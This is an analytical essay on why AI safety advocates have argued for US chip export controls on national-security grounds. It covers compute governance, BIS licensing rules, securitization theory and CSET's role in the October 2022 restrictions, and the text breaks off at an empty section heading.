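# AI safety advocates and the national-security case for chip controls

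## Why computing power can be controlled, and two reasons for doing so

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI). China hawks, the policymakers and analysts who favor confronting or containing China whatever they think of AI, support these restrictions as a way to stay ahead of a rival. Many AI safety advocates support them too. Their main stated concern is severe harm from advanced AI, including the possibility that humans lose control of it. That concern seems to have little to do with which country owns the chips, yet several of the most prominent advocates have made their public case for chip controls largely in terms of China.

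Safety advocates took an interest in chips because they are the easiest input to an AI system to control. Some critics object that making the national-security case for chip controls, with its talk of rivalry, draws attention and policy away from reducing AI risk. Others object that it strengthens hawkish policy and speeds up an AI race, which safety advocates have more reason than most to fear. Defenders answer that the national-security argument is true, effective, or both.

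### What the chips do

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To train a model, the developer's computers run it on example data, measure the error in its output, adjust the weights to reduce that error, and repeat this over an enormous amount of text or images. Nearly all of this is simple arithmetic that can be done in parallel, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that engineers first developed for drawing images on a screen. Running the trained model for users is called inference. "Compute" means the computing power used in both stages. Its usual unit is the operation, a single step such as multiplying two numbers.

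Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months, growing about 350-million-fold in 13 years. Chips improved much more slowly, with performance per dollar doubling every two years or more, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips and connecting them. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model, one at the leading edge, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a handful can run it afterwards.

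Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make computing power a good point of control for governments. One is that large clusters are hard to hide, because they fill buildings the size of several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. Another is that a chip's owner can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can restrict a published algorithm this way, because anyone can copy it for free. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Talent is even harder to control, because researchers have civil liberties and there is no agreed way to measure talent.

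Chips have specifications, and people can count them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* uses company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates, with no special access, and finds that large cloud companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. The method also works for China. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of the largest one in the United States.

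The supply chain for advanced chips is also concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that provide over 60% of AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and Google and Amazon design much of the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds them. A few governments acting together can therefore decide who gets the best chips, a degree of control they have over almost nothing else in software.

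Control over computing power may not last. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, a developer could train its equal on about 1,200 chips after four years at the slow end of that range, or on fewer than 1,700 after one year at the fast end. Sastry and colleagues add that export controls may push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Control can still gain time, but how that time should be used remains an open question.

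### How an export control works

An export control is a government rule that forbids selling listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or requires a license to do so. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether a seller needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). BIS expects to refuse applications under a "presumption of denial" and weighs each sale under "case-by-case review." The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 from presumptive denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. Sellers must meet conditions, such as shipping to China no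 more than half of what they ship to American customers. Until late 2026, Chinese companies could rent time on chips abroad that they could not buy, a gap that McQue described in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) as BIS moved to close it. Since November 19, 2026, anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data center that provides significant compute to China-headquartered companies has needed a license, wherever the data center is (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

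The export control system already favors arguments about foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration's *US Export Licenses* lists national security, foreign policy, regional stability, and the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons among the reasons for control. The argument that AI is dangerous whoever builds it fits none of these well. Export controls also don't restrict what American companies do with American chips at home. Advocates who want to use these controls, the strongest existing means of controlling compute, therefore have to talk about foreign buyers regardless of tactics.

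### Two rationales and one training run

The safety rationale for controlling compute is that advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, relies almost entirely on this rationale. Barnett's plan would have states prohibit any training run above a set amount of compute, gather large clusters into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would let people get around the limit. Every participating state would apply these rules at home and submit to checks by the others. The plan focuses on training because once a dangerous model exists, a thief or a rival needs only a copy of the weights and a few chips to run it.

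The national-security case for chip controls is that they protect the United States and its allies from a rival, chiefly China. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, argued that China could use domestically made advanced chips to start arms races or strengthen surveillance, and could drive American and allied chipmakers out of business. CSET recommended keeping China dependent on imports by denying it the equipment to make such chips, while broadly permitting sales of the chips themselves for peaceful commercial use. The goal of national security does not settle which chips to sell. BIS also cited that goal, specifically the need to maintain American technological superiority, when it loosened the rules in January 2026.

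| | Safety rationale | National-security framing |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces restrictions | Every developer above a size threshold | China, and companies with Chinese parents |
| The threat | AI that causes severe harm or escapes human control | A rival state with stronger AI |
| What counts as success | Nobody trains a catastrophically dangerous model | The United States and its allies stay ahead |
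| American developers | The same limits apply | Free to build, with limits on foreign sales |

A person can take both threats seriously. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) treat a rival's victory as a real danger, along with war and the loss of human control over AI. But they think that racing to prevent a rival's victory makes the other two dangers worse. Someone who accepts all three dangers still has to decide which rule to support.

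Suppose a company plans a training run of 5×10^26 operations, about what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI. If the company has 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and 40% of this capacity does useful work, the run takes 5×10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4), or about 12.5 million seconds, a little under five months.

If the company is in Shanghai, both rationales imply that it should not be able to buy or rent the chips, so a China hawk and a safety advocate could sign the same letter to Congress without compromising. A Malaysian data center hosting this run would far exceed the November 2026 threshold for remote access, which equals roughly 570 chips at the performance ceiling of the January rule.

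If the same company were in Texas, someone worried about China would welcome the run, and the government might reasonably help with permits and electricity. The safety rationale would be largely unchanged, because the model would be the same and its makers would be just as likely to lack control of it. The United States once had a weak domestic rule of this type. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, a fifth of the size of this one, and to share the results of safety tests. It set no cap, and it ended in January 2025.

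A policy can also satisfy the safety rationale but not the national-security one. If the chips stayed in Shanghai but the company used them to run an existing, well-understood model for hospitals, Barnett's plan would allow it. A hawk who wants to hold back China's economy would not, though CSET's recommendations might. If Beijing offered to accept a cap on training, with inspectors, an advocate of the safety rationale would have most of what they wanted, while a hawk would have to ask whether the deal gave away an American lead. Some advocates, including Anthropic's leaders, try to join the two positions by claiming that a larger American lead allows more time for safety work. Without an argument of that kind, the two sides agree on restricting sales to China and very little else, and those sales happen to be what export controls can restrict.

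### The advocates and their funder

The safety advocates come from several kinds of organization. Some work at university centers, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, or at research nonprofits, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Both had authors on the paper by Sastry and colleagues, as did OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Sastry and colleagues cited the American controls as proof that governments could govern compute, but said they were not calling the policy wise or effective and warned that it could worsen geopolitical tensions. Among think tanks, CSET matters most here, although it covers security and technology in general and only part of its work fits the label "safety advocate". Campaign groups include the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful models. Barnett's institute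 does both research and campaigning. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the only major AI company in the group. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with safety as its stated mission.

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion. It began funding AI safety in 2015 and credits itself with having "jumpstarted" the field (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its stated reason is a market failure, in which companies collect the rewards of faster AI while other people bear the risks, so companies underinvest in safety. That argument does not involve rivalry with China, but Open Philanthropy was also a major funder of CSET, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

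Critics emphasize these ties. In the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), the analyst Paul Triolo describes how a general concern about misuse of AI, which took hold in "AI alignment circles", turned into a policy aimed at China. Former CSET officials in the White House and the Commerce Department then helped write it. Triolo's chronology is plausible, but as an account of motive it conflates at least three things people can do when they argue from national security.

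AI safety advocates can sincerely believe the national-security case for chip controls. Triolo quotes a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coalition of democracies to gain "a clear advantage" in powerful AI, and contrasts it with Amodei's 2017 warning that a US-China race could be a perfect storm for safety catastrophes. That looks like a change of mind, or a judgment that the race would happen anyway, and is not evidence that Amodei was insincere.

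AI safety advocates can make their case in terms their audience cares about. An analyst who fears losing control of AI may talk to a Senate committee about China because the committee cares about China and the analyst wants the proposed rule anyway. Evidence of this would be a person giving different reasons to different audiences. Some forms of it are open and fairly harmless. Barnett's paper proposes a plan that would bind every state, but its opening sentence puts "risks to national security" ahead of risks to humanity.

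AI safety advocates and national-security advocates can also form an alliance, backing the same bill for different reasons. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET could reflect such an alliance or a shared belief, but we can't tell which from the grants alone.

The Texas training run is a decent way to tell these advocates apart. A safety advocate who sincerely holds the national-security view may well want the run to go ahead. A translator will want to restrict it, but may not say so in the hearing on China. An ally of the hawks can publicly call for restricting it, but risks losing them. A sincere believer may be wrong about China, and an ally may concede too much in exchange for the hawks' support. A translator's listeners may accept the threat as described and act on it, a process that securitization scholars study.

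## Securitization theory and the choice between nation and humanity

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in a 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and their approach is called the Copenhagen School. The theory is useful for thinking about chip controls because anyone who applies it has to say whose survival is at stake, whereas people can call something a "security issue" without specifying this.

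### How an issue becomes a security issue

The process starts when a person or body, the securitizing actor, claims that something faces an existential threat and asks for extraordinary measures to protect it, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that normal politics would not allow. The thing to be protected is called the referent object. The actor's claim and request are a "securitizing move", which becomes securitization only when an audience accepts it, a condition that *Reconceptualizing the Audience in Securitization Theory* traces to the school's founding texts.

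Suppose an analyst tells a Senate committee that China's army will overtake America's if it gets the best AI chips, and asks for a ban on selling them. The analyst is the securitizing actor, the United States is the referent object and the committee is the audience. The move succeeds with the senators if they back the ban and fails if they don't, though the officials who write the rule are a further audience. Now suppose the analyst says that an uncontrollable model could kill everyone, wherever its developers live. The referent object is now humanity, and the fitting measure is a limit that applies in the United States as well as China. But no committee represents humanity, so the analyst has to ask American senators to accept a burden on everyone's behalf.

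The theory grew out of a chapter by Wæver, *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), which compares the word "security" to a bet or a promise because saying it performs an act. An official who calls something a security matter claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to block it. Wæver was wary of such claims. Many progressives at the time wanted to widen "security" to cover the environment or welfare, and Wæver replied that the word always brings in defense and the state. State elites then decide what the threat is and what to do about it. An AI safety advocate who persuades Congress that chips are a security issue should therefore worry that Congress may settle on a different threat from the one the advocate had in mind.

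According to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), calling an issue securitized means only that the portrayal of a threat has persuaded people. This can happen whether or not the threat is real. So we can describe the case for chip controls as a securitizing move and still think that Chinese military AI is dangerous.

### Routine, risk and scale

The 1998 theory explains dramatic speeches better than it explains licensing decisions. Scholars of the Paris School, a rival approach, argue that officials also create security issues through routine tools such as watchlists, databases, forms and inspections, which nobody announces as an emergency. Export controls look similar. A licensing officer who refuses a sale under a presumption of denial makes no speech about survival, yet thousands of such decisions determine who supplies China, so a study of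 speeches alone would miss much of the policy.

Olaf Corry also added a distinction between threats and risks in a 2012 article on climate politics. He argued that people often use security language to describe conditions that might lead to harm and to ask for precautions, without pointing to an enemy about to strike. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use a later version of this distinction, which the table below applies to chips.

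| | Threat-based security | Risk-based security | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers describe | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that governments can manage |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs against other goods |
| A matching policy on compute | A ban on sales to a rival | Extra safeguards on large training runs | Weighing export revenue against possible misuse |

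The boundaries between ordinary politics, risk-based security and securitization are blurry. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as risk-based security, but say its reporting rule for large models could also count as ordinary politics, since drug and aircraft makers face similar rules. They think a system in which a government registers, monitors and controls every model above some level of ability would probably need securitization first. Barnett's plan to cap training runs is at least that demanding. Advocates of the safety rationale therefore can't avoid security language simply by not talking about China, because their plan also asks for exceptional measures, on behalf of a different referent object.

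The idea that humanity can be a referent object was controversial within the Copenhagen School. In 1995 Wæver argued that "security" refers to the state and that global security had no tradition of thought behind it. Buzan and Wæver (2009) were more open to the idea in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, where they called securitization above the level of states macrosecuritization. They still considered it rarer, because states and similar groups easily come to see one another as threats, while a speaker who wants to protect every individual, or the whole world, struggles to find an audience.

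A macrosecuritization need not be about humanity, though. The Cold War is a standard example, and its sides were alliances. Jacobsen, Wæver and Gad, in *Greenland in Arctic Security*, trace how that conflict cascaded down to other scales and sectors, including a forced relocation in Greenland. Some writers on AI want to protect "the free world", which is larger than a state but still has an enemy. That is also a macrosecuritization, but it has little in common with a plea for human survival.

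### Why national framings tend to win

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears wrote a doctoral thesis on why states so often fail to protect humanity. Sears defended it in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023) and died in a fire in Montreal the following March. A memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces the abstract. Sears uses the term "macrosecuritization failure" to mean that states repeatedly fail to take exceptional steps to keep humankind safe. The thesis studies three cases: the international control of atomic energy (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI (from 2014).

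Sears argues that because no world body can speak for humanity or act to protect it, the great powers decide the matter among themselves, under one of two narratives. Under "humanity securitization" the danger is the technology and everyone needs protection from it, which leaves room for agreement. Under "national securitization" the danger is the other power, and each state puts its own strength first. Which narrative prevails depends on how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence the domestic groups pushing each narrative have over the state, and what political leaders themselves believe about the threat. Macrosecuritization fails when these factors favor the national narrative and fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the existential threat.

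Atomic energy is the clearest failure. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear activity, inspect for violations and punish them, with no great power able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once this system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The talks failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

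All three of Sears's conditions worked against international control of the bomb. The distribution of power was about to change, because the American monopoly was new and plainly temporary. The people pressing the case for humanity were scientists and some sympathetic politicians, who had to compete with military planners for the government's ear. Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a 2026 journal article that builds on Sears. The summary also attributes the outcome partly to timing. In 1946 people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity's existence. By the time most of them saw the danger, governments had organized their defenses around nuclear weapons, and getting rid of them had become very difficult.

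Explaining this doesn't require much attention to narratives. Florian Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, attributes weak cooperation on new technologies to uncertainty and the uneven distribution of material capacities. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, so any plan favored Washington if it froze the situation before the Americans disarmed, and Moscow if it disarmed them first. Even if both governments had cared deeply about human survival, they could still have failed to agree. The atomic case therefore supports Sears's account but gives us little reason to prefer it to Rabitz's.

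Efforts to protect the ozone layer went much better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined during the Cold War, and every member of the United Nations now belongs to it. The protocol also restricted trade in these gases with countries outside it. These restrictions depended on what a country did, so a country could escape them by joining.

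The ozone layer may not count as a successful macrosecuritization, and it is not one of Sears's three cases. The danger was global and the response was firm, but diplomats worked with schedules, exemptions and later a fund for poorer countries, which looks more like Corry's risk management than an emergency response. Each government also had less at stake. No army needed refrigerant gases to defeat a rival, a few companies made most of the supply, and substitutes were on the way. Advanced chips also come from a few companies, but governments think AI will decide military contests, and a powerful model has no harmless substitute.

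The Biological Weapons Convention falls between these two, which suggests that Sears draws the line between nation and humanity too sharply. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up their biological weapons programs out of national self-interest and negotiated the treaty afterwards. The United States stopped its program partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. This made everyone safer, though by less than it seemed, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own program. They add that if Washington made companies guard their AI model weights to keep China from copying them, terrorists would also find the weights harder to steal. On this view, the effect of a securitization depends less on the referent object than on how people describe the threat and which measure they choose.

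This is the best theoretical defense available to safety advocates who argue from rivalry, and it gives them a test of whether a measure that protects a nation also protects humanity. Guarding model weights seems to do both, but other measures protect a nation while endangering humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that rivalry can push states to militarize AI, spend more on the race and take less care, and that a state that fears losing might even attack another's data centers. Chip controls could help or harm humanity, because they slow one competitor but may also convince both governments that they are in a race.

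The humanity narrative also has critics. In a 2020 article, Sears proposed "existential security", a policy framework with humankind as its referent object. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether it would safeguard humanity or globalize power. Their worry makes sense in Wæver's terms, because if naming a threat to a nation gives its government special rights, naming a threat to everyone might give somebody special rights over everyone. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, instead criticizes the national approach to nuclear weapons. National security is supposed to ensure survival, so a national policy that ends in catastrophe fails even by its own standard.

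### Two counts of official language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also looked for the national and human narratives in 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, CNN, and the *New York Times*. They tagged passages with 30 codes, some drawn from the theory and some added after a first reading, and counted how often each code appeared. "Security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255.

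How often the codes occurred together is more informative. "Militarization" coincided with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic", while "regulation" coincided with "catastrophic" 19 times and with "adversary" once. In this sample, at least, the two pairs of codes barely overlapped. The safety rationale and the national-security framing are separated in roughly the same way, and advocates who argue from rivalry are trying to connect the two.

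Government bodies differed. In Biden's executive order, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defense, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%, and the report referred to China 696 times. Most technical groups spoke of humanity rather than the nation. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, called for an international regime. The main exception was a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, which treats the "free world" as the thing to protect and China as the danger. The writer Gideon Futerman has since used Sears's argument to criticize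 it.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an agency's mandate shapes its language, and that the party in power perhaps does too, though they call the evidence on parties inconclusive. The mandate explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it. They searched for documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risk or emerging threats, so the counts don't show how common such language is. The highest "militarization" score, 43.7%, belongs to a congressional research report titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which is unsurprising given its subject. They also place Project 2025, a political program by conservative think tanks, in the technical group, where it is a second exception. They don't report checking whether another reader would have coded the passages the same way. Both work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic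 Risks, a research group with an interest in the risk-based approach they recommend.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts on AI from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. They slid a 15-word window along each text and recorded which terms appeared together. They scored each pair of terms with normalized pointwise mutual information, log₂[P(x,y) ÷ (P(x)P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x,y), where P(x) is the share of windows that contain x and P(x,y) is the share that contain both terms. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means that the terms appear together as often as expected by chance.

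In the European texts, the word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" (0.517). In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.383), followed by "reliability" (0.342). In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely associated with "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to govern different things: a certifiable product in Europe, a system to optimize in the United States, and a piece of social infrastructure in China. They argue that this "structural incommensurability" explains failed coordination better than rivalry does.

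The American result is much weaker than it looks. Guo and Zhang do not say how many documents they used, and "safety" occurs only 26 times in the American set. "Finance" ranks among that set's five most influential terms despite occurring only six times. A single use of a word can fall into at most 15 windows of 15 words. In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" each fall into 15 windows, of which 14 and 12, respectively, also contain "safety". One use of each word would produce these counts, so the claim that Americans treat safety as an engineering property may depend on a single passage. The European link is far better supported, since "health" occurs 83 times in the European texts.

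Even if the result were solid, rivalry would still be part of the explanation. Washington can refuse to sell a chip to China whether or not the two governments mean the same thing by "safety". Guo and Zhang's finding is more directly relevant to the other option, an agreement to protect humanity, because negotiators might sign a text about AI safety and later find that they had promised different things.

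The two studies also describe the United States quite differently because they use different texts. The leading American terms in Guo and Zhang's list include "privacy", "discrimination" and "employment" but no word for a foreign rival, while the defense commission's report refers to China throughout. Public documents also record securitizing moves but rarely show whether an audience accepted them, which the theory treats as the decisive step. They don't show what an author privately believed either, so word counts can't distinguish sincere believers in the China threat from translators.

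### Can the theory predict?

There is a good case that securitization theory only describes securitization after it has happened. If an issue is securitized when an audience accepts the securitizing move, we learn that it was securitized by seeing the audience accept it. Critics complain that the Copenhagen School never specified which audiences count or what makes them receptive, and Wæver resisted the idea that the theory should explain why people securitize things.

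Some later versions of securitization theory do make a prediction. If Buzan, Wæver and Sears are right, a threat from an enemy should get higher priority than a threat without one, even when the second is more dangerous. *Emergency measures?* (McDonald 2024) discusses a case that fits. Western states gave terrorism a prominent place on their security agendas in the early 2000s, although climate change is clearly the more fundamental threat to life. For AI, this implies that "China will get ahead" should persuade more officials than "nobody can control this", whichever is truer.

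Sears's thesis is close to a forecast because its last case was unfinished. Sears defended it in the month when Washington issued its first sweeping chip controls on China, and a national narrative has driven chip policy ever since. But in 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which refers to potentially catastrophic harm. Sears's three conditions could fit either event, because nobody specified in advance how to measure domestic groups' influence or a leader's beliefs. A more specific forecast came from outside securitization theory. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, Jade Leung's 2019 Oxford thesis on the politics of emerging technologies predicted that states would restrict AI developers for national security reasons, through policies such as export controls.

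The theory is also weak on what happens after an audience accepts that something is a security threat. Farrand's *Promising security, delivering dependency* examines the European Union's effort to present access to semiconductors as a matter of survival. The effort persuaded its audience, but presenting an issue this way implies urgent action, and building chip capacity takes many years. Export controls avoid part of this problem because a government can block a sale quickly. That may be one reason securitizing chips leads more readily to denying them to others than to slow work such as building up inspection capacity or safety research.

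So the theory gives us one rough prediction, that enemies persuade better than accidents, and a set of questions to put to each case:

- Who made the claim, and to whom? An argument in a Senate hearing and one in a research paper may come from the same person and differ a good deal.
- What did the speaker want to protect: the United States, the free world or humanity? Some speakers name more than one, and then it matters which of them the proposed policy would protect.
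- Did the audience accept the claim, and did it accept the version the advocate intended? A committee can agree that chips are dangerous in Chinese hands and hear nothing about danger in American ones.
- What measure followed, and would it still make sense if China disappeared as a competitor? Rules for guarding weights would. A ban on sales to one country would not.
- Would the same measure probably have passed without the safety advocates? China hawks had their own reasons for wanting chip controls, and if those reasons were enough, the advocates deserve less of both the credit and the blame.

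## Georgetown researchers and the October 2022 chip rules

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration all but ended sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines China would need to make its own. Several officials who designed the policy had come from CSET, which opened at Georgetown in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy. If AI safety advocates have ever influenced American chip policy, these rules are the most likely example. But CSET's researchers rarely gave safety reasons for their proposals, so it is hard to tell what part AI safety played.

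### The machines that print chips

Chipmakers label each generation of chips by size in nanometers (nm). Smaller numbers mean smaller transistors, the switches that do the calculating, so more of them fit on each chip. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019), published by CSET in December 2019, argued that China's supply chain was weakest in photolithography, the step in which a machine uses light to print the circuit pattern onto silicon. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the advanced machines. Without them, and without American and Japanese tools for other steps, Khan expected Chinese factories to make 90 nm chips at best, when leading AI chips were at 16 nm or below.

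Governments already required licenses for these machines but often granted them, so the new policy would mostly mean refusing them. Khan did not go as far as recommending it. Toolmakers would lose sales (Applied Materials, the largest, earned 30% of its revenue in China), and some might move abroad to escape the controls. China might also retaliate.

CSET was close to the AI safety community at this point, but Khan's brief included little of that community's worry. Khan cited Allan Dafoe, who led a center on AI governance at Oxford, and thanked Carrick Flynn, who had worked there. But the idea Khan took from Dafoe was about trade, that a country is vulnerable when a few foreign suppliers control something it can't do without.

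### From 3% to 0.2%

Four months later, Khan and Flynn (2020) argued in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands should refuse to sell China machines for making chips at 45 nm or below. They based their case on what China's government might do with good chips, naming autonomous drones, hypersonic and nuclear weapons, and tools for surveillance and oppression. These are all deliberate uses of technology that works as intended. The risk that an AI system escapes its makers' control is different, and it also applies to democracies with good chips.

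They also argued that a subsidized Chinese leading-edge factory would displace an American, Taiwanese or South Korean one, because each factory cost more than $10 billion and the world could support only a few. SMIC, China's top chipmaker, received subsidies worth over 40% of its revenue, against roughly 1% to 3% for TSMC, Intel and Samsung. Chinese companies made only about 2% of the world's chipmaking equipment, so they couldn't replace what the three governments withheld.

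Khan and Flynn then estimated what equipment controls would do. They measured each country's share of chipmaking both by wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, and by the number of transistors on those wafers, which they called quality-adjusted capacity. Chinese companies had 15.2% of the world's wafer capacity but only 3% of its transistor capacity, because most of their factories were old. If controls eventually closed every Chinese-owned factory working at 45 nm or below, those shares would fall to 10.6% and 0.2%.

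The factories at risk processed about a third of China's wafers but made more than nine-tenths of its transistors. The gap is wide because transistors shrink in both length and width. If node labels such as "14 nm" were exact measurements, a 14 nm wafer would hold (90 ÷ 14)², or about 41 times, as many transistors as a 90 nm wafer.

The 0.2% figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it counts only factories with Chinese owners, and foreign companies such as TSMC and Samsung also ran advanced factories inside China. If those factories were counted and allowed to keep buying equipment, China's share would fall from 6.1% to 3.3%. The 0.2% estimate also describes China's share after the existing machines wear out, and assumes that Chinese engineers can neither maintain nor replace them. Khan and Flynn's best evidence for that assumption was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that the United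 States cut off in 2018. American and Dutch toolmakers withdrew their staff at once, and its new $6 billion factory stopped work. The case shows how a sudden shock can affect one company, but it is weak evidence of what a whole country can do in ten years.

Khan and Flynn wanted the United States and its allies to keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial use, and to refuse only its military and surveillance agencies. They expected these sales to deprive China's own chipmakers of customers, because a Chinese company that can buy good foreign chips has little reason to pay for worse domestic ones. In a note, they added that controls on chips might be inadvisable until the controls on chipmaking equipment had worked.

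In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) kept to that order and listed more options, including controls on design software and on large purchases of cloud computing. Khan still advised governments to permit most commercial chip sales and to avoid acting alone where China had other suppliers, and also suggested offering to relax controls in exchange for cuts in Chinese subsidies.

The papers of 2019 and 2020 do not mention loss of control over AI. The closest passage is in the 2021 summary, where Khan wrote that democracies in control of chip production could ensure that technologies "are developed and deployed safely and ethically". A reader worried about loss of control could take "safely" to cover it, but the dangers Khan went on to name were arms races, surveillance and the loss of Western chipmakers. CSET covered AI safety separately, in explainers for policymakers.

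The papers leave out the safety rationale for chip controls. This is weak evidence about motive, because a researcher who feared uncontrolled AI and one who feared only the Chinese army could both have written them. It is much better evidence that officials heard a case for controls that did not include AI safety.

### Into the White House

Two accounts of what happened next depend on people who took part. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a history of the administration's China policy, and warns that its interviews may contain "self-aggrandizements". In 2025, The Wire China, a news magazine, spoke to more than two dozen officials from the Biden and Trump administrations.

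Jason Matheny, CSET's director, became deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security in 2021. Tarun Chhabra, who later went to Anthropic, became senior director for technology on the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. Khan and Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor and CSET fellow, also joined the NSC staff. They worked with Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

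They had instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition, according to The Wire China, and later extended the plan to AI chips. The NSC's senior committee approved a strategy in the summer of 2021, and a first set of controls was ready by the end of that year. The agencies then argued about the controls for months. The NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy departments wanted them to be strict, while the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative were more doubtful.

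Treasury officials told the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that China would catch up regardless. They preferred to keep Chinese AI running on American chips, which would give Washington leverage, and they feared that a cutoff would push Beijing to build its own industry. Khan and Flynn had given a similar reason in 2020 for continuing to sell chips. The CSET alumni were now arguing against half of CSET's published advice, before anyone could know whether the equipment controls had worked.

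President Biden sided with the NSC. Then in August 2022 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises around the island. One official told Carnegie that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". Officials had kept the work fairly secret until then. In securitization theory's terms, the audience that mattered was the president and a few cabinet members, and the public speeches came after they were persuaded.

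### What the rules restricted

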